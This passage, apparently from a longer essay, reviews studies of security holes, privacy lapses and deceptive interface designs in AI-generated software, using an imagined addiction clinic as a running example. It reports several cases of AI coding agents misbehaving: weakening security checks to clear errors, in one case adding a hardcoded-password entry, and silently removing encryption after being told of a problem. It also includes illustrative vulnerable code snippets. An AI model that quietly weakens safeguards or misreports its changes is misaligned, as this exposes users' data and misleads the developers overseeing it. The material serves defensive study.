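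An attacker can also disguise a known attack. One SusVibes task comes from html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous code from web text. The flawed version removed the code before converting unusual characters, such as the wide forms of "<" and ">", into standard ones. A script tag written with the wide forms therefore passed through as harmless text and then became a working tag. A test with an ordinary script tag would not have caught this. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 was the only model in Endor Labs' tests to avoid the flaw, by converting the characters first.

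The catalogue's rules can last longer if they state the effect to prevent. "Remove script tags from the input" fails against the wide characters, but "no script from a user may run on the finished page" still applies. The security tests of Patir and colleagues each specify an attack and an effect it must not have, and accept any defence that prevents that effect. An agent given such a rule could try thousands of unusual inputs, including wide characters, and might find a new way to cause the effect without knowing anything about attackers.

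A new kind of effect is a much harder problem. Leaks through running time were once new, and a test that checked only outputs would have missed them however many inputs it used. The catalogue now includes them. When somebody discovers another kind, MITRE can add it and Al Mamun and Uddin can rebuild their version from the new release, but until then every agent that relies on the catalogue has the same gap. An attacker who can read the catalogue also knows what the agents have checked.

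Other entries identify a relevant weakness but not the rule that would fix it. For example, the catalogue lists missing access rules, but it doesn't specify which of a clinic's staff may read a patient's notes. The next section covers this kind of problem. Even when a rule looks complete, whether it is adequate can depend on who is likely to attack. Suppose the addiction clinic lets patients cancel an appointment by replying CANCEL to a reminder, and the program accepts the reply only from the patient's own number. An agent searching the catalogue might well find a warning about missing authentication, meaning a failure to check who is making a request, and could point to the check on the number. But a husband who wants his wife to stop treatment can pick up her phone and cancel every appointment, and nobody can write a test for that until someone has thought of him.

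## Access rules in 200 deployed web applications written by AI

An access rule says which user may read or change which data. No catalogue of weaknesses can supply these rules, because two clinics running the same software may want different ones. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited the security of 200 AI-written web applications that were already online. Faulty access rules were the most common problem.

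### How the audit worked

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions. They found 74,800 projects and dropped those that were tutorials, poorly documented, or very small or large, which left 38,078. From these they kept the 9,041 applications in which an AI had written the first version and at least 90 per cent of both the saved changes and the lines of code. The median application had about 8,000 lines and went from first change to last in just over eight days.

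About 96 per cent were web applications, and 984 of those were online. The researchers picked 200 of the 984 at random. Two coding agents each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time, and produced 11,150 reports of faults. Merging the duplicates left 2,125. Another agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers independently examined each remaining fault and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

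Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 per cent) had at least one fault. Broken access control, a missing or incomplete check on who may do what, affected 64 per cent of them. It accounted for 339 faults, many more than injection weaknesses such as the forged header.

The audit seems to have been thorough, since two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the applications and found nothing it had missed. But Deng and colleagues didn't audit comparable applications written by people, so the figures can't show that AI writes worse access rules than people do. All the code was also public, and companies' private software may differ.

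### Three classes of cause

For each fault, the researchers read the code, its history and its comments to work out the cause. They sorted the causes into three classes.

Knowledge defects caused 752 faults (63.4 per cent). In these cases, the agent or the user didn't recognise something that security required. Most of them broke what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which safe software has to follow even though nobody mentions them in the request. One program took a reply from an outside service and put it straight into a web page, with a line that amounts to this:

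```
document.write(JSON.stringify(reply))
```

If the reply contains code, the visitor's browser runs it. The program should first have converted the special characters into harmless text.

Objective defects caused 274 faults (23.1 per cent). Here a quick demonstration, or getting rid of an error message, took priority over security. One application had to store tokens that let it act for its users on another service, and "encrypted" them like this:

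```
private encrypt(text) {
    return btoa(text)    // Base64, for demo
}
```

Base64 only rewrites data in a different set of characters. Anyone can reverse it without a key.

The other 160 faults (13.5 per cent) were memory defects. An agent had added a protection in one place and not in others, or had never come back to finish something temporary. In one program, the agent wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of addresses, but left 11 older ones open:

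```
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)   // key needed
app.post('/extract-frames-scene', handler)     // no check
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)       // no check
```

Memory defects like this one should be the easiest for an agent with no model of people to avoid. A short script can list every address the program answers and report those without an access check, and someone then only has to confirm which are meant to be open. The comment "for demo" suggests that objective defects don't come mainly from ignorance, so a model of people may not do much to prevent them.

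Some of the knowledge defects break general rules, such as "scramble passwords before storing them" and "make every check on the server". These rules hold for a clinic and a shoe shop alike, so someone can write them down once for all agents. Other defects break rules that hold only for one organisation, such as which colleague may open which file. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the 339 access faults were of each kind.

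### Which instructions reduced the faults

The researchers then took 70 of the faults, restored each program to its state before the fault appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The standard set-up was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing. With three attempts per fault, each set-up had 210 runs.

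| Set-up | Runs in which the fault came back | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 | 25.7 |
| Told that the code must be ready for production | 23 | 11.0 |
| Given a set of security-hardening instructions | 25 | 11.9 |
| Told to write well-structured code | 48 | 22.9 |
| Told to review its changes | 50 | 23.8 |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2 |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5 |
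| Given a detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7 |

Identical runs often ended differently, so the small differences mean little. For instance, the stronger model did worse than the standard one by only one run. But the two best set-ups cut the number of faults by more than half, and the detailed request nearly doubled it.

The requests behind that last result all asked for the same feature, and none mentioned the security rule at stake. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agent's working notes that technical detail made it follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgement about security. This is a problem for human-blind agents because they depend on precise requests. If the person writing the request forgets the access rule, the agent has even less judgement to fall back on.

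The phrase "ready for production" contains no security rule. It presumably works by drawing on what the model has learned about software that real people depend on, and a blind agent may have learned much less of that. The hardening instructions are more likely to help a blind agent because they state what to check. With them, hidden-rule faults came back in 6 of 66 runs instead of 16, but unfinished temporary code came back in 6 of 21 runs either way.

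In 90 of the 434 runs where the fault came back, the agent had noted the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues recommend preventing an agent from finishing a task while a risk it has noted is unresolved. This would also work for an agent with no model of end users, as long as something other than the agent's own judgement flags the risk.

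### Who may read Ana's diagnosis

Imagine that the addiction clinic wants a web page showing the details of each visit, including the diagnosis. Ana and Ben are patients, Dr Cole treats Ana, and Dana is the receptionist. The developer asks for "a page where people can look up a visit". At least five access rules fit that request, and they give these answers when someone asks for Ana's diagnosis:

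| Who asks | No check | Anyone signed in | Ana only | Ana and her doctor | Ana and all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Someone not signed in | shown | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Ben | shown | shown | refused | refused | refused |
| Dr Cole | shown | shown | refused | shown | shown |
| Dana | shown | shown | refused | refused | shown |

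A developer who tests the page from Ana's account alone sees only the first row, where all five programs behave the same. No number of tests from that account can distinguish "the owner may read this" from "anyone may read this".

Adding Ben's account exposes the first two programs. The condition to test is that

read(u, diagnosis of v) = refused, whenever u and v are different patients

An agent with no model of end users can run this test across the whole site. It creates two patient accounts, uses the first to visit every page and fill in every form, and records the requests the browser sends. It then resends those requests from the second account and again without signing in, and reports any reply that contains the first patient's data. It should also check whether the resent requests can change or delete that data, since someone who can't read the first patient's appointment may still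 be able to cancel it.

Some of the access the agent reports will be deliberate. For example, a mother's account may let her see her young son's visits. Someone has to go through the list, but it will probably be short.

The last three columns are harder to choose between. Testing the program from Dr Cole's and Dana's accounts shows which of the three rules it follows, but not which one the clinic wants. That may depend on considerations that aren't in the code. Dana may need the diagnosis to know how long a visit will take, or which patients can't wait. But in a small town she probably knows many of the patients, and some might stay away if they thought she could read their files.

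Even "Ana's doctor" is ambiguous. A program can check the database to see that Dr Cole treats Ana. But if another doctor covers for him on Tuesdays and the rota is only on paper, a program that follows the rule exactly will lock that doctor out while they are seeing Ana.

The auditors in Deng and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. They could see that a stranger was able to read a patient's file, but they would have assumed that a rule showing every diagnosis to every receptionist was deliberate. The 64 per cent figure therefore probably leaves out many applications whose rules work as written but give some colleagues access they shouldn't have.

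### The Lovable fault

Many websites that Lovable builds store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The visitor's browser sends queries directly to the database, along with a key that is public by design. Row-level security protects the data through rules in the database that specify who may read or change each row of a table. If a table has no such rules, a visitor can edit the browser's query to request the whole table.

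On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer tried this on Linkable, a site built with Lovable, and obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable. He and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same thing on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). In 170 of them (10.3 per cent), the script found data that the rules should have protected, including names, phone numbers and payment details. It didn't look behind any login page, so the true number may have been higher.

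In April 2025, Lovable added a security scanner, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. Both of these would have passed:

```
create policy p on visits for select
    using (true);

create policy p on visits for select
    using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

The first rule lets everyone read every visit, while the second lets patients read only their own. A scanner that signed in as two different patients would have detected the difference immediately.

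Testing with two accounts is not always enough. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the rules seemed to work for signed-in users. But when he removed the part of the request that identified him, the database let him read everything and add a record for himself that was marked as paid. The test above therefore includes a request that doesn't identify a user. Lovable's own platform later had the simpler kind of fault. According to SC Media's *Lovable AI coding platform faces scrutiny over data exposure*, a researcher with a free account could read other users' source code and database passwords because the platform didn't check who owned them.

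NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the fault as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. But Lovable's customers include people who have never programmed. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that the company had told them their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while advising a human security review for sensitive data. Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted in the article, thinks the design is at fault. He says the odds of getting the rules right are "extremely low" when users connect directly to the database, and would instead have the application fetch only what each user may see.

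### Applications that anyone could open

Some applications expose data because they were left without access rules by an author who assumed nobody else would find them. In May 2026, the Israeli company RedAccess reported finding about 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Its researchers had searched Google and Bing for the web addresses these platforms give their customers' projects.

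News reports disagree about how many of these were dangerous. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), which draws on a WIRED article, says more than 5,000 had practically no security and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. No one knows how many private applications the platforms host, so the reports can't show what share leak.

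RedAccess sells security to companies and found the applications while doing research for its customers, so it benefits from alarm about them. Axios verified several cases itself, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with its customers. RedAccess also reported finding conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. WIRED couldn't be certain that the data it saw was real, but RedAccess says a few dozen owners confirmed the exposure when it contacted them.

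Three of the platforms objected, and Netlify didn't reply. Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, said that public applications are supposed to be accessible and that users can make them private with one click. Lovable complained that the report it received had no web addresses to investigate. Wix, which owns Base44, said the same, and added that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. It also pointed out that anyone can easily build an application full of fake data that looks real.

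Masad is right that an application isn't faulty just because it is public. The code that displays a restaurant's menu may be nearly identical to the code that displays a hospital's staff schedule, but only the menu should be public. However, RedAccess's researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said his own mother builds things with Lovable and he doubts she will think about who should have access to what.

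### Denying access unless someone grants it

The standard remedy is to deny access by default. The program rejects every request unless a rule explicitly allows it, and new applications are private until the owner publishes them.

Closing access by default makes a forgotten access rule easier to notice. The mistake locks out someone who needs the data, so a functional test fails or a user complains, whereas with open access every functional test would still pass. This helps an agent with no model of people a lot, because ordinary tests can catch missing permissions without anyone having to imagine a person looking at data they shouldn't see.

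According to Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026), browsers and other programs can no longer reach a new table through Supabase's standard interface until the developer grants access. This became the default for new projects on 30 May 2026 and is due to apply to existing projects on 30 October. It would protect the tables in Lovable's sites that no page needed to read. But a page that lists a user's own visits needs access to the table of visits, so the developer still has to write a correct rule about which rows it may show.

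A closed default also causes errors, which agents are good at removing. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 faults they studied to agents that had fixed a visible problem by weakening a security control. In one case, the agent got round a login error by adding a second way in, with the password written in the code. Supabase told its users that its new error message includes the exact command to grant the missing access. This is convenient for a developer who has decided to grant it, but an agent trying only to clear the error may run the command too.

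At the clinic, suppose the receptionist's screen fails because it can't read the table of visits. Either of these commands repairs it:

```
grant select on visits to receptionist;
grant select (patient_id, starts_at) on visits to receptionist;
```

The first rule gives Dana the whole table, including the diagnoses, while the second gives her only the patient's number and the time of the visit. Both pass a test that checks whether she can see today's appointments, so a developer can require the agent to start with no permissions and keep the narrowest set that passes the tests. The agent could do this mechanically, by removing one permission at a time and rerunning the tests.

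The narrowest set is only as good as the tests. If the old screen showed Dana the diagnosis for no particular reason and a test copied from it checks that the diagnosis appears, the agent will keep that permission. Refusing access can also be dangerous. If a patient collapses in the waiting room and the only doctor present has never treated her, she could die because the program hides her list of medicines. A clinic might want to let any doctor open any file in an emergency and record who did it, but the agent can't write that rule until somebody foresees the emergency.

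So someone who knows the clinic has to make the remaining decisions, but the agent can make that easier. With four kinds of visitor (patient, doctor, receptionist, and someone not signed in), five kinds of data and four actions (create, read, change and delete), there are 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 permissions. The agent can list them from the database, set them all to "no", and ask the clinic's manager which ones to change. She can probably do this in an afternoon, and she may notice that the clinic doesn't need to store some of the data.

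But the list covers only the roles and data already in the database. It includes whether receptionists may read diagnoses, and the manager might reasonably say yes, but it doesn't include whether Dana may read her brother-in-law's, because the database doesn't record that they are related.

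## Personal data in Android apps generated by AI

Data minimisation is the principle that software should collect, send and keep only the personal data its purpose needs. It limits the damage from other mistakes. For example, if a clinic's database is exposed, nobody can read a diagnosis there that the clinic never stored. Much of what the principle requires is the same for every organisation, so even an agent with no model of end users might be able to meet those requirements by following a set of coding rules.

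For *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 prompts, each describing what an Android app should do without mentioning privacy. One was for an app that shows the weather near the user. Cursor and three language models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each wrote a complete app for every prompt. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

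Gemini's 30 apps contained 46 instances of risky data handling, compared with 57 each for GPT-5.2 and Cursor and 59 for Claude. When Liao and colleagues added 31 coding guidelines to the prompts, the count fell to zero for all four systems. If that result holds up, written rules can largely substitute for a model of users.

### Ten scenarios and how to check them

The guidelines cover ten scenarios, which the researchers found by reading the code of 1,114 open-source apps. For each scenario, the table gives the careful practice and the number of times the 120 apps written without guidelines did not follow it.

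| Stage | Careful practice | Risky instances |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Declare only the permissions the code uses | 12 |
| Permission | Ask for a permission when a feature needs it, not at launch | 19 |
| Collection | Read only the fields needed from a record | 17 |
| Sending | Send outside services only what they need | 6 |
| Storage | Keep sensitive data out of logs | 15 |
| Storage | Limit what automatic backups copy | 104 |
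| Storage | Keep encryption keys in the phone's protected storage | 9 |
| Storage | Leave fingerprints and faces to the phone's own system | 0 |
| Storage | Encrypt stored account data | 20 |
| Retention | Delete data once the app no longer needs it | 17 |

Backups account for 104 of the 219 instances, just under half.

An automatic checker looked for the risky versions. It finds some of them from the Android functions that an app calls, and others from the app's settings files. For logs and network traffic it uses taint analysis, which marks sensitive data where it enters the program and follows it to where it leaves. Suppose the addiction clinic offers its patients a diary app that contains these lines:

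```
String note = diaryBox.getText().toString();  // typed by the user
String line = "saved: " + note;
Log.d("Diary", line);                         // written to the log
```

The checker marks the typed text, follows it into the second variable and reports that it reached the log. The check needs a list of sensitive sources and a list of places where their data shouldn't go, but no information about who keeps diaries or who might read them. An agent with no model of people could therefore follow the rule "do not log raw user input" and run the check itself.

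Two of the researchers checked how often the checker raises false alarms by inspecting up to 30 flagged real apps for each scenario. They judged the flags correct for 77 to 100 per cent of the apps, depending on the scenario. They didn't estimate how many faults the checker misses.

### Common practice or Android's defaults

Liao and colleagues also ran the checker on 9,875 real apps, each with at least 10 million downloads. Of these, 46 per cent had backup turned on with no rule limiting what it copied. So did 28 of the 30 apps generated by each of GPT-5.2, Claude and Cursor, and 20 of the 30 generated by Gemini. Neither the real apps nor the generated ones mishandled fingerprints or faces. Liao and colleagues conclude that models learn risky practices from real code and amplify them.

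The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the models leave Android's defaults in place. Android backs up an app's data unless the developer turns this off, and in 4,345 of the 4,577 real apps with unlimited backups, the developers had not changed the default. An agent that writes nothing about backups gets the same result even if it has never seen anyone else's app. The default for fingerprints is safe because Android does the matching and reports only whether the match succeeded, so the models' perfect score there may be due more to Android's design than to the training data.

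The comparison can't show amplification either, because the real apps are very popular products, while the models probably learned from a much wider range of code, and the study gives no backup figure for its open-source apps. The study found some evidence related to data minimisation in 76 per cent of the popular apps, but that figure appears to include good practices such as clearing old data, so it is not a rate of violations.

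Asking models to write apps for a system where backups are off by default could help distinguish between the explanations. If models imitate what they have seen, they should sometimes turn backups on, but if they merely leave things out, backups should stay off. This matters for human-blind agents because one that hadn't learned from human code might avoid the imitated habits but still leave things out.

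### Testing the zero

Liao and colleagues wrote both the guidelines and the checker, based on the same ten scenarios. The zero is good evidence that the four systems can follow these guidelines, but much weaker evidence that the apps handle data well in situations the guidelines don't cover or where the checker would miss a problem.

Thirty apps per system is also a small sample. If one app in ten still had a fault, a system would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing 30 clean apps (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04), so a fault rate slightly below 10 per cent is compatible with the result. Pooling all 120 apps would suggest a lower rate, but the four systems worked from the same prompts and guidelines, so their results aren't independent.

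The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't report whether the apps still worked. An app without its location feature can't request the user's location too early. In SusVibes, telling an agent to think about likely weaknesses reduced the number of working features. Something similar could have happened here without affecting the count.

A working app can comply with the rules in a way that hurts its users. Liao and colleagues accept two remedies for unlimited backups: limiting what they copy or switching them off. Switching them off is easiest for an agent that only has to satisfy the checker. But if a patient who has kept the clinic's diary for a year then loses her phone, she loses the whole diary. With backups on, she could restore it to a new phone, but it might also appear on the family tablet if her husband set that up from her backup. The checker can't determine which outcome she would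 mind more.

Other attempts to improve code with instructions have had more mixed results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review and controlled re-evaluation, found that stating requirements helped less than expected and that newer security prompts often only changed which weaknesses appeared.

A fairer test would use faults labelled without reference to these guidelines. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) contains over 1,900 violations in source code, each linked to an article of European data protection law. Researchers could use them to find out what the checker misses before running it on generated apps again.

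Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* describes an independent trial in which an experienced programmer built software with AI tools. It covers only four projects and gives no error rates. After the programmer raised problems with a messaging program's encryption, the AI removed the encryption without saying so, and the program kept sending messages as before. A health app stored passwords without a salt, the random data that makes stolen passwords harder to crack, and let administrators see users' combined health data by default. Written rules could have prevented the removal of encryption and the unsalted passwords. Whether administrators should see the combined data depends on who they are and what users expect them to see.

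### What a purpose needs

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), makes data minimisation a legal duty. Under Article 5, organisations may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and only as much as those purposes require. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires organisations to build these limits into their systems. By default, a system must limit how much personal data it collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it.

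The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A clinic in Dublin couldn't transfer that duty to a coding agent.

Part of Article 25 of the GDPR is easy to turn into a test. A system must not make personal data available to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned acts to allow it. To check this, an agent could create an account, leave every setting at its default, sign out and search for the account's data.

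The word "necessary" is harder to test. Let D be the permissions an app declares, C the permissions its code uses, and N the permissions its purpose needs. Liao and colleagues' check and the principle of minimisation then require different things (⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second):

- The check: D ⊆ C
- The principle: D ⊆ N

Suppose a weather app reads the user's location and contacts, and declares permission for both. It passes a check that compares the data an app declares with the data it collects. But the app needs only location, so it breaks the principle of data minimization. A program can work out from the code what an app declares and collects, but what the app needs depends on what it is for.

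If the purpose is precise, an agent can work out part of N by experiment. Suppose the weather service gives one forecast for each square of 10 kilometres. The agent can replace the user's exact position with the centre of the square and confirm that the forecast stays the same. In general, a coarser version g(x) of the data x is enough for a function f if

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x

By the same test, the clinic's reminder program needs a phone number and an appointment time but not a diagnosis.

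This stops working when the purpose is open-ended. Suppose the clinic wants to predict which patients will drop out of treatment, and adding home addresses raises the share of correct predictions from 80 to 81 per cent. The addresses help, so the experiment can't rule them out. Somebody has to decide whether one more correct prediction in a hundred justifies holding every patient's address. Article 25 requires controllers to take account of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and an agent with no model of people can't estimate those risks.

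Software can enforce many such decisions once people have made them. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions against declared purposes and the categories of data each purpose needs. For example, it can detect marketing without prior consent, or the disclosure of a person's data after a request to erase it. It does not assess the risks of a planned use of data. A record of consent also cannot show whether the consent screen was misleading, a problem the next section discusses.

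### Whether a disclosure suits the setting

Data can be necessary for a purpose and still go to the wrong person. Helen Nissenbaum, a professor at Cornell Tech, developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity to deal with this. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity in Online Proctoring Systems in Higher Education* (2023) quotes her description of privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", rather than a right to secrecy or control.

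The theory describes a flow of information by five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, called the transmission principle. A flow is appropriate if all five fit the norms of the setting. In every row of the table below, the clinic passes on the fact that Ana has missed two visits, so the person, the sender and the information stay the same.

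| Recipient | Condition | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Cole | In confidence, to treat her | Yes |
| Her employer | The employer asked | No |
| Her sister | Ana asked the clinic to tell her | Yes |
| Her sister | The sister asked | Probably not |
| Her probation officer | A court ordered the treatment | Depends on the law and what Ana agreed to |

A rule based only on the type of data, such as "never disclose health information", gives the same answer for every row, so it must be wrong for some of them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that relying on types alone also fails because AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Ana's calendar may not mention a diagnosis, but clinic visits at seven every morning suggest that she is taking methadone. They don't accept that AI can infer everything from everything, and they would keep the type of data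 as one consideration among several.

An agent with no model of people could enforce the whole table if someone filled in the last column and the program recorded who had asked for what. Computer scientists have tried to supply programs with such norms in advance. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), early researchers took them from legislation and expressed them in formal logic, and later researchers surveyed people about which information flows they considered appropriate. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that these attempts tend to treat norms as fixed, although they depend on roles and values and change over time.

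Some researchers avoid the difficulty by giving the model a general instruction. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, quotes the example "share minimal information with third parties". This instruction doesn't settle whether an ambulance crew should learn about Ana's methadone.

### Asking the developer

*PrivacyAkinator* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a more practical way to obtain the missing decisions. The researchers first watched 12 students and junior engineers work through a privacy risk method from NIST. The participants often missed important decisions unless something prompted them, so the researchers built a tool to do the prompting. A developer describes a planned system, a language model expands the description into detailed requirements, and the tool asks multiple-choice questions about the decisions still open. It chooses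 its questions based partly on design decisions that a language model extracted from 10,000 news articles about privacy.

One example is a feature that tracks whether people on a video call are paying attention. The draft design puts a clock icon next to anyone who isn't paying attention and keeps the results for 30 days. The decisions to settle include whether participants know about the tracking, whether the host needs results for each person or only for the group, and how long to keep the results.

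On 30 real examples of data use, the tool raised 94 per cent of the key decisions privacy experts had identified. In a trial with 24 participants, developers identified 47 per cent more key decisions with the tool than with NIST's method, in 73 per cent less time. Its answer options included only 77 per cent of the choices found in the real systems, so a developer who just picks from the list will sometimes miss the right answer.

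A blind agent could follow the answers, much as it could follow the clinic manager's list of 80 permissions. It would have more trouble producing the questions, because Li and colleagues use a language model trained on human text to tailor them to each system. It could use a fixed list instead, but the questions would be vaguer, and vague wording was one of the things that confused the novices using NIST's method. The developer still has to judge how likely and how serious each harm is.

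The clinic could ask its patients some of the questions about the diary app, since they know better than the developer whether they want their entries in a backup. They won't all agree, so the app would probably have to let each patient choose, and someone would have to design a screen for that choice.

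## Deceptive and inaccessible designs in generated web pages

The clinic's diary app needs a screen where each patient chooses whether to back up her entries. Suppose the clinic charges $3 a month for backups, and the developer asks the agent for a page with a checkbox and a "Continue" button. Either of these lines would do:

```
<input type="checkbox" name="backup"> Back up my diary ($3 a month)

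<input type="checkbox" name="backup" checked> Back up my diary ($3 a month)
```

The only difference is that the second box is already ticked when the page opens. Both versions work as specified, because the app starts backups only if the box is ticked when the patient presses "Continue". But a patient who presses "Continue" without reading the line gets backups only in the second version. She pays for something she didn't want, her husband may find her entries on the family tablet, and the clinic's database records that she agreed.

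In the terms of requirements engineering:

- R: the app backs up the diary ↔ the patient wants a backup
- S: the app backs up the diary ↔ the box is ticked when she presses "Continue"
- K: the box is ticked when she presses "Continue" ↔ she wants a backup

K depends on what the patient notices and believes, so no test of the software can establish it. The page also influences whether K is true, whereas the handbrake's software had no such influence on its driver. Similarly, a cancel link in tiny, pale letters works for everyone who finds it, but its design makes it hard to find. Designers use the terms "deceptive design" and "dark pattern" for interfaces that steer users into choices against their interest.

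### An audit of 1,080 shop components

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models produce such designs. They first posted the study in February 2025, and the published version covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, all from early that year. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores don't describe current models.

Each of the four models wrote code for 15 parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. Every prompt asked for something that closely resembled a real shop. A third of the prompts added nothing else, a third added nine company goals, such as maximising sales and time on the site, and a third added seven usability rules, such as giving users clear feedback. Each model made six attempts at each part with each type of prompt, which gave 15 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 1,080 components.

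The models also had to explain their choice of colours and layout, what would make the component appear, and what users could do with it. Four people with backgrounds in interaction design then labelled the components using a published classification with five main strategies. A label counted only if at least two of the four agreed.

They found at least one deceptive design in 603 components (55.8 per cent) and two or more in 330.

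| Strategy | Instances | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | 671 | A sign-up form that asks for an email address but has no privacy policy |
| Forced action | 167 | A membership window with no button to close it |
| Social engineering | 149 | A cancellation page that dwells on what the member will lose |
| Obstruction | 37 | A shopping cart with no way to remove an item |
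| Sneaking | 37 | A high rating that doesn't show how many people gave one |

All 72 banners advertising deals had at least one deceptive design, compared with about 6 per cent of search panels.

The definition is broad. In 226 instances the fault was a colour, often bright red or green on the main button, and the designers judged it partly by the model's explanation. One explanation was that red would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales", and the same button might have passed without it. A real shop might also have put the missing privacy policy elsewhere on the page. But the components had no JavaScript, so the audit may have missed tricks that depend on a page changing while someone uses it.

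Chen and colleagues compared their results with *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which examined about 11,000 shopping websites made by people. Social engineering made up 91 per cent of the deceptive designs on those sites but 14 per cent of those in the generated components. These shares don't show whether people or models produce deceptive designs more often.

No audit of this kind appears to cover models from 2026. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lin, proposes testing 600 designs from tools such as Cursor but reports no results.

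### What the prompts changed

Each kind of prompt in the first study produced 360 components.

| Added to the prompt | With a deceptive design | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | 246 | 68.3 |
| Nothing | 189 | 52.5 |
| Usability rules | 168 | 46.7 |

Company goals with no mention of deception still led to 57 more deceptive components. Usability rules led to only 21 fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues think such rules can even encourage persuasion. For example, a model can satisfy a rule about visibility by giving a sales banner more vivid colours.

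Their second study tried three other additions. One told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. Another listed six things not to do, such as hiding important information or making an action harder than necessary. The last listed 12 human values to respect, including privacy, informed consent and autonomy. The study used six of the shop parts and the two models that had produced the fewest and the most deceptive components, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the 216 new components with matching ones from the first study.

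| Added to the prompt | Gemini, out of 36 | DeepSeek, out of 36 | Both, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 17 | 39 |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Direct instruction | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Six things not to do | 16 | 17 | 33 |
| Human values | 11 | 17 | 28 |

The appeal to human values did best, but differences this large would turn up by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). The whole improvement also came from Gemini, since DeepSeek produced 17 deceptive components both with and without the list of values.

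Where the values did help, the model had to interpret them for a web page. It applied informed consent by labelling a button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now", and calm by using neutral colours. A human-blind agent couldn't do this. The six prohibitions would hardly help it either, because "important information" means information that matters to a person. It would need rules such as "no optional purchase starts out ticked". Lin proposes another check that a machine can do, comparing the sizes of the "Accept" and "Decline" buttons.

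### Whether a blind agent would deceive less

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that models of people make manipulation easier. If so, an agent without such models would probably produce fewer deceptive designs, because it can't set out to exploit guilt or hurry that it doesn't represent. At least 273 of the 1,061 instances in the audit seem to draw on knowledge of people: the 226 uses of colour and 47 messages that play on a customer's sense of loss.

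But in at least 278 instances, something is missing. These include 114 cases of missing information, 109 sign-in or registration windows that users couldn't refuse, 31 components with no way back and 24 ratings without context, though some may count the same missing button twice. An agent with no model of end users leaves out whatever the request doesn't mention, as it did with the clinic's opt-out, so it would probably make these mistakes about as often.

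A coding agent might also copy persuasive designs without understanding them. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that manipulative designs are common on the web, so a model trained on web pages can reproduce them as ordinary conventions. The audit can't show how much of the deception came from copying, partly because its prompt called for pages like those of real shops.

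An agent could also arrive at deceptive designs by trial and error. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the one that scores better. *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) blames aggressive testing of this kind for making manipulation a standard engineering practice. Suppose the clinic tests its two checkboxes on 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in each group want backups:

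| | Empty box | Ticked box |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who want backups | 100 | 100 |
| Buyers who didn't notice the box | 0 | 250 |
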